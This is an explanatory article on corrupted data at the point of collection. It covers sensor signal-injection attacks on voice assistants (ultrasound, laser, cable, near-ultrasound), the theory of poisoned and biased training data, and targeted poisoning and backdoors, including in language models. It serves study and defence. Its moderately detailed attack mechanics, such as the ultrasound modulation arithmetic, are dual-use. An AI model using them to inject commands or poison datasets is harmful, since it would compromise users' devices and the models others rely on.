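# Corrupted data at the point of collection: tampered sensors and fake or biased open datasets

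## How data enters an AI system and how it can be wrong

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems today use machine learning, in which a program called a model derives its rules from a large number of examples, its training data, rather than from a programmer. People then give the trained model new inputs, such as a photograph, a spoken question or a row of figures. Both the training data and the new inputs come largely from sensors and datasets. Sensors, such as cameras, microphones and thermometers, turn physical events into numbers. Datasets hold records that somebody has already gathered. Many are open datasets, which anyone may download, and on many platforms anyone may also upload one.

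Sensor readings and dataset records can be wrong before any model receives them, because someone interfered with them or because nobody checked them. The data collection stage covers everything until a reading or record goes into storage or passes to the software that prepares it for a model.

### From a voice to a number

When someone says "Hey Siri" to a phone, the voice arrives as a pressure wave in the air, which must be converted into a series of numbers before software can use it. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a modern sensor into four parts, which the signal passes through in order. The first is the transducer. In a microphone, a thin membrane moves with the wave, and a second element converts the movement into a voltage. That voltage is weak and noisy, so an amplifier enlarges it and a filter suppresses unwanted frequencies. An analogue-to-digital converter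 then measures the voltage at regular intervals and expresses each measurement as a number. This path from a physical quantity to a number is the sensor chain.

Apple's 2017 article *Hey Siri* describes how its devices detect that phrase. The microphone delivers 16,000 samples a second. Software turns them into frames, each describing the sound spectrum of about a hundredth of a second, and passes about twenty frames at a time to a neural network that recognises the phrase. The network receives only these frames, so if they contain the pattern for "Hey Siri", the phone wakes even if nobody spoke.

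A false pattern can get into the frames because no part of the chain is perfect. For example, a converter that samples 16,000 times a second can represent frequencies only up to half that rate, 8,000 hertz. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of sensor weaknesses by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), gives the formula for what happens when a higher frequency gets past the filter. It appears in the recording at a lower frequency, equal to its distance from the nearest multiple of the sampling rate. A tone of 15,000 hertz would appear as one of 1,000 hertz, though no such tone was in the room. The survey also distinguishes the inputs a sensor is meant to register from the others it responds to. A microphone should register sound between 20 and 20,000 hertz, but real microphones also respond to ultrasound, and some even to laser light.

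Signal injection means making a sensor report something false by sending it sound, light, heat or radio energy. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false but plausible signal. Jamming blocks the true signal, so the system gets no usable reading rather than a wrong one. Cryptography can protect a reading on its way from the converter to the processor, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that nothing authenticates the measurement itself. Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker could also hide a malicious circuit in a sensor before it is sold.

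### From a web page to a training set

A written record takes a longer route into an AI system. Suppose a local historian's web page gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, uses an automated program to copy a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the program collected 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts between 2 and 18 June, including 479 million addresses that the organisation had never visited before. Nobody could read that many pages, and the historian's page is copied with the rest, wrong date included.

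A company that wants to train a language model downloads archives of this kind and filters them. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a fairly typical sequence, used for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Software strips menus and page code from the main text, drops addresses on a list of malicious sites, keeps pages in English or Chinese, and removes repetitive material, sensitive material and near-duplicates. Two specialised models then grade what remains.

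A factual error such as a wrong year can pass through the filters applied to web data. According to *FLUX* (2026), most pipelines for Common Crawl data share one design, with rules against repetition, language identification and coarse quality thresholds, and none of those steps checks statements against the facts. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" as a classifier's prediction of how useful a document will be for training, not a measure of the document's own merit. *CORTEX* (2026), whose own pipeline does assess factual accuracy, lists no such step for C4 or DCLM, two well-known rivals. The figures in *CuraWeb* (2026) show that filtering mostly removes copies. Deleting exact duplicates reduced 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of Common Crawl to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites removed only another 2.3 billion. Neither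 step would remove a unique false page on a respectable site.

Data can also enter an AI system as an uploaded table. For example, someone puts a spreadsheet of patient measurements in a repository with a short description, and a developer downloads it, deletes the incomplete rows and trains a model on the rest. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) lists the usual steps in assembling a dataset as collection, selection, encoding and labelling, transformation, validation and storage. A developer can carry out all of these steps carefully and still be relying on whatever the uploader supplied. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written jointly with American, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that reveal any later change to it. A checksum cannot show whether the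 patients existed, so the developer also needs the data's provenance, a record of who collected it, where, when, how and from whom.

Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, so the developer receives whatever those addresses hold on the day of the download. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) notes that developers have more control when they gather their own data. Few do, because building an AI system from scratch costs so much that developers often use ready-made datasets, according to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues.

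### Where collection stands in the life cycle

*Artificial Intelligence Security* (Hu, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) links particular threats to stages in the life of an AI system, from data collection and preparation through training and inference (running a trained model on new inputs) to deployment. During collection, attackers can spoof sensors. During preparation, they can use scaling attacks, in which an image's apparent content changes when software resizes it. During training, they can use poisoning, which means planting records in the training data to change what a model learns. During inference, they can use adversarial attacks, which rely on inputs designed to produce a wrong answer.

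The American standards agency NIST uses a different life cycle with six stages, the second of which is "Collect & Process Data". The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) has four, and puts data gathering under design but pre-processing under development. Hu and colleagues' scheme is more useful for studying corrupted data because it treats collection as a separate stage. However, a poisoned record does its damage during training but usually gets into the data much earlier, when someone edits a web page or uploads a file, so a developer who first considers poisoning at the training stage has started late.

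### Sensor or dataset, accident or design

Most faults at the collection stage can be sorted by whether they arose in the sensor or the dataset, and whether they were intentional.

Both sensor readings and datasets can be corrupted by accident or on purpose. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (2022) gives the example of a badly calibrated sensor that raises false alerts, and notes that a system trained on its data will also be inaccurate. The attacks surveyed in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) include playing a tone at a motion sensor's natural vibration frequency, which makes a stationary device register movement. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a hypothetical example of an accident in a dataset, in which a data source switches from miles to kilometres after a model has learned from miles. The new figures are correct in kilometres, but the model misreads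 them all. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a deliberate attack on a developer who merges records from two sources, one trustworthy and one controlled by the attacker. The attacker keeps the alterations small enough to get past the people who inspect records during labelling.

These categories overlap, since a faulty reading that goes into storage is also a faulty record, as the calibration example shows. Intent is even harder to establish, because a wrong number looks the same whoever is to blame for it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's rule of thumb is that gradual change in a system's performance suggests data drift, in which the world naturally moves away from the training data, while abrupt change suggests an attacker. But an attacker who made small changes over many months would also produce gradual change, which the rule would attribute to drift.

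### Fake, biased, mislabelled and planted records

Four kinds of bad data are easy to confuse, and a check that finds one may miss the others. If each chest X-ray in a collection comes with a diagnosis, that diagnosis is its label, the answer attached to a training record. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, defines supervised learning as a model learning from such pairs how to get from the input to the answer.

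A fake record, such as an X-ray entry for a patient who never existed, does not describe the real person, object or event it claims to describe. Data owners sometimes replace personal details with realistic invented ones to protect privacy, but the resulting records are not fake in this sense if the owners openly disclose the change. A mislabelled record describes a real case but has the wrong label, such as "healthy" on a real X-ray showing pneumonia. A tired annotator can mislabel a record by mistake, or a saboteur can do it deliberately. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (2024) counts intentional mislabelling among the attacks on a model's life cycle.

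A dataset is biased when its records, taken as a whole, differ systematically from the cases the model will be used on. A collection of genuine, correctly diagnosed X-rays would still be biased if all the patients were adults and the model were meant for a children's hospital. The same collection might work very well for an adult clinic. A biased dataset may also contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the world. If most of the pneumonia cases came from one hospital, that hospital's mark on the images would predict pneumonia, and a model could learn to recognize the mark instead of the disease.

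A planted record is one that somebody adds to a dataset to change what a model learns. It may be fake or mislabelled, but it may also be accurate. For example, someone could bias a collection by uploading a thousand genuine photographs, and an audit that checked each one for accuracy would find nothing wrong. Some planted records are meant to create a backdoor, which is model behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small square in the corner of an X-ray.

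### Misleading a model and teaching it

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) treated the inputs of a running model and the collection of its training data as separate points of attack. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, an attacker can influence a model's output by changing its input, and can influence the model itself by changing its training data.

An inaudible signal that triggers the "Hey Siri" detector wakes the phone once. When the signal stops, the phone works as before because the model inside it has not changed. A broken or sabotaged sensor can mislead a model repeatedly, but replacing the sensor fixes the problem. An error that a model has learned from a false record is much harder to remove. Every copy of the model can repeat it in similar cases, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the damage can extend to other models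 built on the first.

An attacker who plants records gains this reach but has less control over the result. A false signal acts directly on one input, and the attacker can often see at once whether it worked, whereas a planted record joins many others that the attacker may never have seen. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe this position as being able to "contribute" to a dataset without being able to read it, and they consider it unusually common and damaging in AI.

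The same corrupted reading can cause both harms. Operators of deployed systems often collect inputs for retraining, so a reading that misleads a model may later become part of its training data.

### When the scene itself is altered

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, warned in 2019 that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could cause a self-driving car to mistake it for a green light. In this example, the camera works perfectly and records the sign as it is, tape included. The error occurs when the model interprets the picture, which is a serious weakness of models but does not involve false data.

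Giechaskiel and Rasmussen illustrate the same distinction with a thermometer. A flame held against it raises its temperature, so the reading is correct. Radio waves that alter a microphone's recording, however, add a sound that was never there. Xiao and colleagues also exclude altered objects from their survey, because such objects exploit no flaw in the sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI*, by contrast, counts placing objects in the surroundings as a sensor attack.

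False satellite-navigation signals are harder to classify. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen reasonably exclude them from their survey of hardware imperfections, because the receiver picks up radio signals as its designers intended and no such imperfection is involved. For someone who relies on the data, the better test is whether the reading correctly gives the quantity the device is meant to measure. A navigation receiver that reports a position forty kilometres from its true location fails this test, so spoofed positions count as corrupted readings. Likewise, a dataset can be wrong even when it was copied exactly, as with the incorrect year that the crawler copied from the historian's page.

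### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show how much harm a given amount of corruption could do, or that a certain check can never work, but only under its own assumptions. Laboratory experiments prove that an attack works against a particular device at a particular distance, but not that anyone has used it, and Xiao and colleagues remark that researchers tend to choose conditions that favour the attack. Evidence of actual use comes from field records, such as logs of disturbed navigation signals, which seldom identify who was responsible. Audits of datasets count the errors already present. Training experiments can measure how much those errors matter by comparing models trained on clean and corrupted versions of the same data, usually on a smaller scale than commercial training. Case histories trace bad data into published research or working products, but good ones are scarce. The Department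 for Science, Innovation and Technology's report reached 23 cases of attacks on AI systems only by including demonstrations alongside real incidents. Tests of defences show how well a remedy held up against the attacks that the testers thought to try.

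## What theory says about corrupted records and sensor readings

A developer who suspects that some training records are false will want to know how many false records a model can be trained on before it becomes unreliable. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant took up this question in 1985, a year after publishing a mathematical definition of learning from examples. The answers since then are theorems, so they apply to every learning program that meets their assumptions, including future ones.

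### How many false examples a learner can tolerate

In Valiant's model, a learner receives examples of an unknown rule, each labelled as fitting the rule or not. It must then produce a rule of its own that is nearly always right on further cases from the same source. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) studied a version in which an adversary has a fixed chance of supplying each example. The adversary knows the true rule, has unlimited computing power and may send anything. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below e if the adversary supplies a share of e/(1 + e) or more of the examples. For an error rate of 5%, that share is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

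The proof makes two different rules produce the same data. Suppose a program must learn from colour which mushrooms are edible, and only two rules are possible. Under both, brown mushrooms are edible and green ones are poisonous. The "red rule" also makes red mushrooms edible and white ones poisonous, while the "white rule" makes white mushrooms edible and red ones poisonous. Under either rule, 95% of the edible mushrooms are brown, so a program that rejects the other edible colour is wrong about 5% of the edible mushrooms.

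Suppose the adversary supplies one example in 21, which is the theorem's 4.8%. If the red rule is true, 20 honest examples of edible mushrooms contain, on average, 19 brown ones and a red one, and the adversary adds a white one. If the white rule is true, the honest examples are 19 brown and one white, and the adversary adds a red one. Either way, the program receives 19 brown, one red and one white, all labelled edible. The adversary treats the poisonous examples in the same way, with green in place of brown. The program can only guess which rule is true, and a larger sample does not help, because the proportions are the same under both rules.

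This argument needs only two candidate rules that disagree in the right way, and every class of rules that Kearns and Li examined contains such a pair. Learning also takes many examples just below the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a minimum number of examples, and part of that minimum grows with the inverse square of the distance to the limit. That part is therefore about a hundred times larger for a learner ten times closer to the limit.

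Kearns and Li also showed that a rule that disagrees with the fewest examples will meet a target error rate of e if the adversary controls less than e/4 of the examples, which is 1.25% for a 5% target. But finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing time.

Random mistakes do much less harm than chosen ones. If an annotator mislabels 30% of the mushrooms at random, a brown one still gets the right label seven times in ten, and a learner with enough examples can find the correct rule. Earlier work by Angluin and Laird, which Kearns and Li cite, showed that for some kinds of rule a learner can tolerate any rate of random mislabelling below 50%. That result requires both positive and negative examples. A learner that receives only positive ones, such as recordings of a wake phrase without any other speech, is far more vulnerable. If the rule is a list of required conditions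 on 100 yes-or-no features, such a learner can tolerate at most about 0.05% malicious examples, or one in 2,000, for a 5% error rate.

All of these limits are on what can be guaranteed. A model trained on data that is 10% false may still work well, since few false records come from anyone who knows as much as Kearns and Li's adversary, and many are not meant to do harm.

### Averages and outliers

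The same difficulty arises when the aim is to estimate a quantity rather than to learn a rule. Suppose that 99 of the hundred thermometers in a hall read 18 degrees and one reads 118. The mean is 19 degrees, while the median, the middle value in order of size, stays at 18. Anyone who controls the odd thermometer can move the mean as far as they like, so a reading of 1,018 would bring it to 28.

Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, gave this problem its standard form. His contamination model is F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the bell curve that uncorrupted readings follow, H is an unknown distribution of any shape, ε is the contaminated share, and F is the mixture the statistician observes. For the thermometers, ε is 1%. Huber warned that the mean can perform "catastrophically" badly after a mild departure from the bell curve. He proposed a compromise between the mean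 and the median, in which a reading beyond a chosen distance from the estimate has no more influence than a reading at that distance. With the distance set at one degree, the estimate for the hundred thermometers is 18.01, and it would be the same if the odd one read 1,018.

Contamination shifts even the median. Suppose honest readings spread around 18 degrees with a standard deviation of one degree, and 10% of all readings are false and very high. The median then settles at about 18.14, however many thermometers there are. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) show in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that no method can remove this kind of error completely, using an argument much like the one about mushrooms. An adversary can take two bell curves whose centres differ by an amount proportional to ε and add different false readings to each so that the two mixtures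 are identical.

Huber's adversary can only add readings, as someone who uploads records to an open dataset can. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, describes a stronger adversary who inspects the honest data and then replaces any records up to a fixed share, which is closer to what someone with editing rights could do. The median withstands this adversary too, with an error of the same order. The comparison is more complicated for learning rules. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who chooses the subset. They found a dramatic difference between learners that must cope with any distribution of cases and learners that face one fixed distribution.

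Most training records contain many numbers, which makes outliers harder to find. Suppose each record holds 10,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical genuine record then lies about 100 units (the square root of 10,000) from the average record, because many small deviations add up. An attacker can plant records that also lie 100 units away, but all in the same direction. If these make up 1% of the dataset, they move the mean by one unit, yet none is farther out than a typical genuine record. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the key difficulty is that nobody can identify such outliers one at a time.

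According to Kamath, until 2016 every known remedy either had a running time that grew exponentially with the number of measurements or had an error that grew with that number. Two groups then found fast methods that largely avoid both problems, and one group's method has an error that does not depend on the number of measurements. The methods examine the records together. In the example, the planted records make the variance in their common direction about a hundred times larger than it should be, so a program can find that direction and remove those records or give them less weight.

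To do this, the program must know how large the variance should be. That is known when the honest data follow a bell curve with a known spread, but not when they are photographs or web pages. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that without some assumption about the honest data the task is impossible, since an adversary could delete the few records that carry the information. A method that discards unusual records can do similar damage without an adversary. If the thermometer that reads 118 hangs next to a fire, its reading is the most useful one in the hall, but it has almost no effect on the median.

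### Skewed samples

Kearns and Li measure a learner's error on the same distribution its honest examples are drawn from, so their theorem does not cover biased datasets.

Suppose a model misreads 2% of adults' X-rays and 20% of children's. If its test set is 95% adults and 5% children, its overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. At a hospital whose patients are half adults and half children, the same model's error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20%, or 11%. The two figures differ even though the labels and arithmetic are correct in both cases.

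A larger test set from the same source would make the wrong figure look more certain. With 10,000 X-rays, the usual 95% margin of error around 2.9% is only about a third of a percentage point. That margin accounts for random sampling error but not for the bias from sampling the wrong population.

If the records state each patient's age, the hospital can correct the figure by weighting the two error rates by its own proportions of children and adults. The accuracy of the correction is limited by the information about the smaller group. A test set of 1,000 X-rays with the same mix has 50 from children, and ten errors among those 50 are compatible with a true error rate from roughly 9% to 31%. If the records omit age or the collection includes no children, the hospital cannot make the correction.

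### One chosen mistake

The same arithmetic makes an attack harder to detect. A group that makes up 5% of a test set cannot lower overall accuracy by more than five percentage points, even if the model gets every member wrong. A single case in a test set of 10,000 cannot lower it by more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested this on a model that classified vehicles. The researchers changed 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, from "truck" to "car". The model then mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about three points, which the researchers considered less than the normal variation between training runs. By these figures, however, about one truck in six was mislabeled, so an audit of the truck labels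 alone would have had a fair chance of finding the changes. Changing 192 labels did not make the attack more successful, and it reduced overall accuracy to 86.4%.

A corrupted share of 0.5% is far below Kearns and Li's limit for a 5% error rate, but an attack of that size can still succeed against a chosen case. The limit concerns the error over cases that arrive at random, so rare cases count for little in it. An attacker who wants one particular patient's X-ray misread can design the planted records around that X-ray.

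Researchers distinguish indiscriminate attacks, which are meant to make a model worse in general, from targeted ones. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) defines a targeted attack as one that changes the prediction for a specific case while affecting the overall loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) as little as possible. The theory of such attacks is recent, and *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) traces the general formal definition to two papers published in 2021. For large models, the share of training data that is corrupted may be the wrong measure, since 250 planted documents have been enough to create a backdoor in language models with training sets of very different sizes.

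An attack's average success rate can also hide how well it works on particular targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object to the usual practice of averaging success over randomly selected targets, because some cases are much easier to poison than others. They use a model trained on clean data to predict which cases are vulnerable. They argue that defenders should find and protect those cases individually, because a targeted attack leaves no trace in the overall distribution of the data.

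### What a signature proves about a sensor reading

Cryptography can partly protect sensor data through digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that a device computes from a number and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the number came from that device and has not changed since the device signed it, but they cannot tell from the signature what happened before the number existed, such as tampering with the sensor.

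In *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020) treat each stage of a sensor as a function that takes in a signal and some noise and passes its output to the next stage. Combining the stages gives y = f(x, n), where x is the physical stimulus, n lists the noise at each stage and y is the final number. An attack changes this to y = f(x, n + a), where a lists what the attacker adds at each stage. Each stage accepts its input as valid, which Yan and colleagues call a "chain of blind trust".

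A thermometer that produces 10 millivolts per degree puts 180 millivolts on the wire to its amplifier when the room is at 18 degrees. The wire can act as an antenna, so an attacker can use radio waves to add another 100 millivolts. The converter then reports 28 degrees, the device signs that number, and the computer that receives it correctly finds the signature valid. A room that really was at 28 degrees would have produced the same voltage, the same number and an equally valid signature, so no calculation on the data can distinguish the two cases. A camera that signs its photographs has the same limitation.

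Putting a sensor's components on one chip does not stop false signals from reaching it. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that a manufacturer can combine the sensor, converter and processor on a single chip with a fully encrypted output, but that sound at the right frequency has still disturbed motion sensors with digital outputs. Mathematical guarantees begin only at the converter. In *Privacy-from-Birth*, De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues (2022) designed a system that provably lets only authorised software read a sensor, and they define the "genesis" of the data as the moment when the physical quantity becomes digital. *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication* (2020) describes a check on the sensor itself. The method applies alternating currents to a sensor and uses the response to recognise the individual device, which would expose a substitute but would not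 stop a genuine sensor from responding to a false signal.

Yan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the sensor. Wang and colleagues drop that assumption, and their hidden circuit changes the functions in the formula. The sensor must measure accurately until a particular physical signal arrives. After that, it can fail, report a fixed false value or follow the attacker's instructions, and its signatures would still be valid.

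Xiao and colleagues classify the ways to add a false signal using a seven-by-seven grid of forms of energy: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. Each cell represents the conversion of one form into another, and a sensor is vulnerable if one or more of these conversions can turn a signal that an attacker can send into an electrical one. A laser aimed at a microphone, for example, heats part of it, the heat causes movement, and the movement produces a voltage. They call this a cross-field weakness, because light is the wrong kind of energy for a microphone. Ultrasound exploits an out-of-range weakness, because it is the right kind of energy but at a frequency the microphone should ignore. Manufacturers mostly test sensors with the signals they are meant to measure, so neither weakness normally appears on a data sheet.

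An attack that has a path through the grid may still be impractical. Xiao and colleagues found no attack that directly used heat, which is hard to send over a distance or change quickly. Attacks with radio waves generally worked only at short range and often needed bulky equipment costing more than $10,000.

Several sensors can be used to check one another. For example, the median of a hundred thermometer readings barely changes if one is false. This works only if most of the sensors are accurate, and Xiao and colleagues point out that interference sent along a shared power cable can reach every sensor connected to it, so the median may be wrong too. Feedback control smooths out random noise but has a similar weakness. A stabiliser that receives false motion readings will correct for movements that never happened, which shakes the device.

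In Yan and colleagues' model, a program that detects attacks may use the signals and noise at each stage of the sensor as well as the final number y. For a device such as a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, the program may also use the pulse that the device sent out.

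## Laboratory experiments on microphones

Voice assistants, such as Siri and Alexa, carry out spoken commands, so anyone who can put false speech into a microphone's output can operate the device. Researchers have done this with ultrasound, laser light and an altered charging cable. Each time, the speech-recognition software received much the same data as it would have from real speech, and a digital signature on that data would have been valid.

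### How ultrasound becomes speech

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sent voice commands to phones and other devices at frequencies above 20 kHz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing. A filter in the sensor chain should remove such frequencies, but the attack works because the false speech arises before the signal reaches the filter.

An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the sound, so that twice the pressure gives twice the voltage. Real microphones depart slightly from this rule. Zhang and colleagues modelled the departure as

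output = A·s + B·s²

where s is the incoming sound, A is the normal amplification and B is the strength of the distortion. The first term changes only the volume, but the squared term creates frequencies that the sound did not contain.

Suppose an attacker wants a microphone to record a 2 kHz tone. The attacker plays a 20 kHz tone, called the carrier, and makes its amplitude rise and fall 2,000 times a second. With t in milliseconds, the sound is s = (1 + cos(2π·2t))·cos(2π·20t). This is mathematically the same as three steady tones, one at 20 kHz and two with half the amplitude at 18 and 22 kHz, so the sound in the air has no 2 kHz component.

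Squaring the sound multiplies these tones together, and the product of two tones is a pair of new tones, at the difference and the sum of their frequencies. The carrier differs by 2 kHz from each of its neighbours, so it produces a 2 kHz tone with both, and the two reinforce each other. The neighbours differ by 4 kHz, and because both are weak, the 4 kHz tone they produce is only a quarter as strong as the 2 kHz tone. The low-frequency part of s² is ¾ + cos(2π·2t) + ¼·cos(2π·4t), where the constant ¾ is not a sound. The filter removes the sums, which lie between 36 and 44 kHz, and the three original tones, but it lets the 2 and 4 kHz tones through because ordinary speech contains those frequencies.

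Zhang and colleagues played this signal to two common types of microphone, and the 2 kHz tone appeared in the output of both. The false tone is already among the speech frequencies when it reaches the filter, so a stricter filter would not have stopped it.

Real speech mixes many tones, and by-products like the one at 4 kHz distort it. To measure this distortion, Zhang and colleagues compared recordings of the word "Hey" with the original. The distortion score was 3.1 when the word was played aloud and 7.6 when it was delivered by ultrasound. Speech recognition usually works at scores below 8. On one tablet, certain carrier frequencies produced by-products stronger than the wanted signal, and recognition failed.

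### Results by device and distance

Zhang and colleagues tested seven speech-recognition systems on 16 devices, including phones, laptops, a watch, a smart speaker and a car. They counted a command as successful only if the device recognised every word. They separately tested whether ultrasound could wake an assistant with a phrase such as "Hey Siri". Ultrasound woke every device that had a wake phrase, and ultrasonic commands worked on all but one of the 16. The distance at which the attacks worked varied widely between devices.

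| Device | Greatest distance for a command | Greatest distance for waking |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | not applicable |
| iPhone 5s | 7.5 cm | 10 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 cm |

Commands failed beyond 30 centimetres on half of the devices. The iPhones in the table all ran Siri, so the differences between them came mostly from the microphones and circuits. Even two iPhones of the same model had different command ranges, 30 and 21 centimetres.

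The researchers also built a program to detect the attack from traces the distortion leaves in a recording. They made 24 recordings of "Hey Siri" in synthetic voices, half of them normal and half delivered by ultrasound, and trained the program on ten. It classified the other 14 correctly. This showed that detection was possible, but only seven of the 14 were attacks, too few to establish how reliable the program would be. A detector that missed a third of all attacks would still catch seven in a row about 6% of the time.

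### Light instead of sound

An attacker cannot gain much range by turning up the ultrasound. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the attacker's loudspeaker distorts in the same way as the microphone, so at high power it plays the hidden command audibly. An earlier team spread the signal over 61 loudspeakers to reduce this effect but reached only 7.6 metres.

Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser at the small opening through which sound reaches the microphone and varied the beam's brightness in step with a recorded command. The microphone's output followed the changes in brightness as if they were changes in air pressure. This attack does not rely on the squared term, because the brightness already varies at the frequencies of speech.

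To find the cause, the researchers opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. The strongest signal came from the chip that turns the membrane's movement into a voltage, because light generates a current in such chips. After they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, only light on the membrane still produced a signal. They think light makes the membrane vibrate, and that both effects contribute when a beam enters an intact microphone.

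Researchers used lasers to send four voice commands to 17 devices: to tell the time, mute the device, order a product and open a garage door. An attack at a given distance counted as successful only if the device recognised every command three times in a row. With a laser more powerful than American law allows for consumer laser pointers, the attack worked on two phones at five metres and on a third at ten. Eleven devices, mostly smart speakers, still responded at the end of a 50-metre corridor. Five devices were sensitive enough to test at the power of a legal laser pointer, and the attack's range on them varied from 40 metres to at least 110, the length of the longest corridor available.

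A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

Most of these tests took place in quiet corridors, with the target on a tripod and its microphone facing the laser. In a more realistic trial, the researchers aimed a laser from a bell tower at a smart speaker on a fourth-floor windowsill 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window, although wind shook the beam. The beam struck only one of each device's several microphones, so an assistant that compared the signals from its microphones could have rejected the command, but none of the tested devices did so in 2020.

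### Cables, tabletops and ordinary loudspeakers

An attacker who controls the charging cable can bypass the phone's microphone. Many phones send and receive headset audio through the charging port, so a cable with extra audio wires can imitate a headset. *GhostTalk* (Wang, Guo and Yan, 2022) describes this as an attack through the power line, although the false speech travels along the added audio wires, not through the mains. The researchers injected 20 commands ten times each into nine phones from five manufacturers, and the phones recognised all of them. Twenty volunteers compared injected speech with ordinary recordings and could not tell the two apart in 150 of 200 comparisons. The attacker's main obstacle is getting the victim to use the altered cable, which might come with a rented battery pack.

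Ultrasound can also travel through a table to a phone lying on it, and a 2020 attack called SurfingAttack used this route. However, the table distorts the signal because vibrations of different frequencies travel through a solid plate at different speeds. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximation in which the speed rises with the square root of the frequency. The 22 kHz tone in the earlier example would then travel about 11% faster than the 18 kHz tone, so the parts of a command would arrive out of sync.

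Liu and colleagues altered the command in advance to cancel this effect. On six phones, their median success rate for waking the assistant was at least 89.8%, while SurfingAttack's was no higher than 74%. The correction helped mainly beyond 55 centimetres, as the two attacks performed equally well up to that distance. On a wooden table, the distance at which half the attempts succeeded rose from 110 to 158 centimetres, and on steel from 49 to 121. These figures may overstate the method's performance, since the researchers had trained their correction on the same table materials. Even with the correction, success fell from 84% on a wooden board 10 millimetres thick to about 33% on one twice as thick.

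These attacks require equipment near the victim. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, removed that requirement by using frequencies that ordinary loudspeakers can play. According to their project page, *What is NUIT?*, the sound lies between 16 and 20 kHz and can arrive over the internet, and the victim's own loudspeaker then plays it to the assistant on the same device or another one nearby. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) report in *METAGUARDIAN* that the attack worked more than 80% of the time at 3.8 metres. However, people are more likely to hear this sound than true ultrasound, and Zhang and colleagues had avoided the range between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear it.

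### Newer devices and language models

The phones in the 2017 experiments are out of date, but newer models still distort ultrasound. Liu and colleagues' attack worked on a Samsung Galaxy S24, released in 2024. Ning and colleagues list nine recent devices, including the iPhone 16 Pro and the Pixel 8 Pro, as targets for DolphinAttack, NUIT and the attack with many loudspeakers. They do not report how often each attack succeeded on each unprotected device, so their work does not show whether newer microphones are harder to attack.

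Imitating the owner's voice has become much easier. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues doubted that an attacker could synthesise "Hey Siri" in a particular person's voice without a recording of that phrase. Instead, they tried many synthetic voices or joined pieces of other recorded words. By 2025 Liu and colleagues could use a voice-cloning model that needed about five seconds of the owner's speech.

Voice assistants in 2017 accepted only commands their makers had defined in advance, such as making a call or opening a web page. Language models with speech interfaces accept free-form requests, so an attacker can ask for more. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sirens' Whisper* that inaudible sound can carry long spoken instructions to these models as well as short commands.

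### Defences tested in 2025

A program that looks for traces of distortion must work on different microphones. Ning and colleagues tested a 2018 detection method on recent devices by recording the same command 30 times on each. One of the method's three features varied by 81% between devices, and on three phones the method classified the attack as genuine speech.

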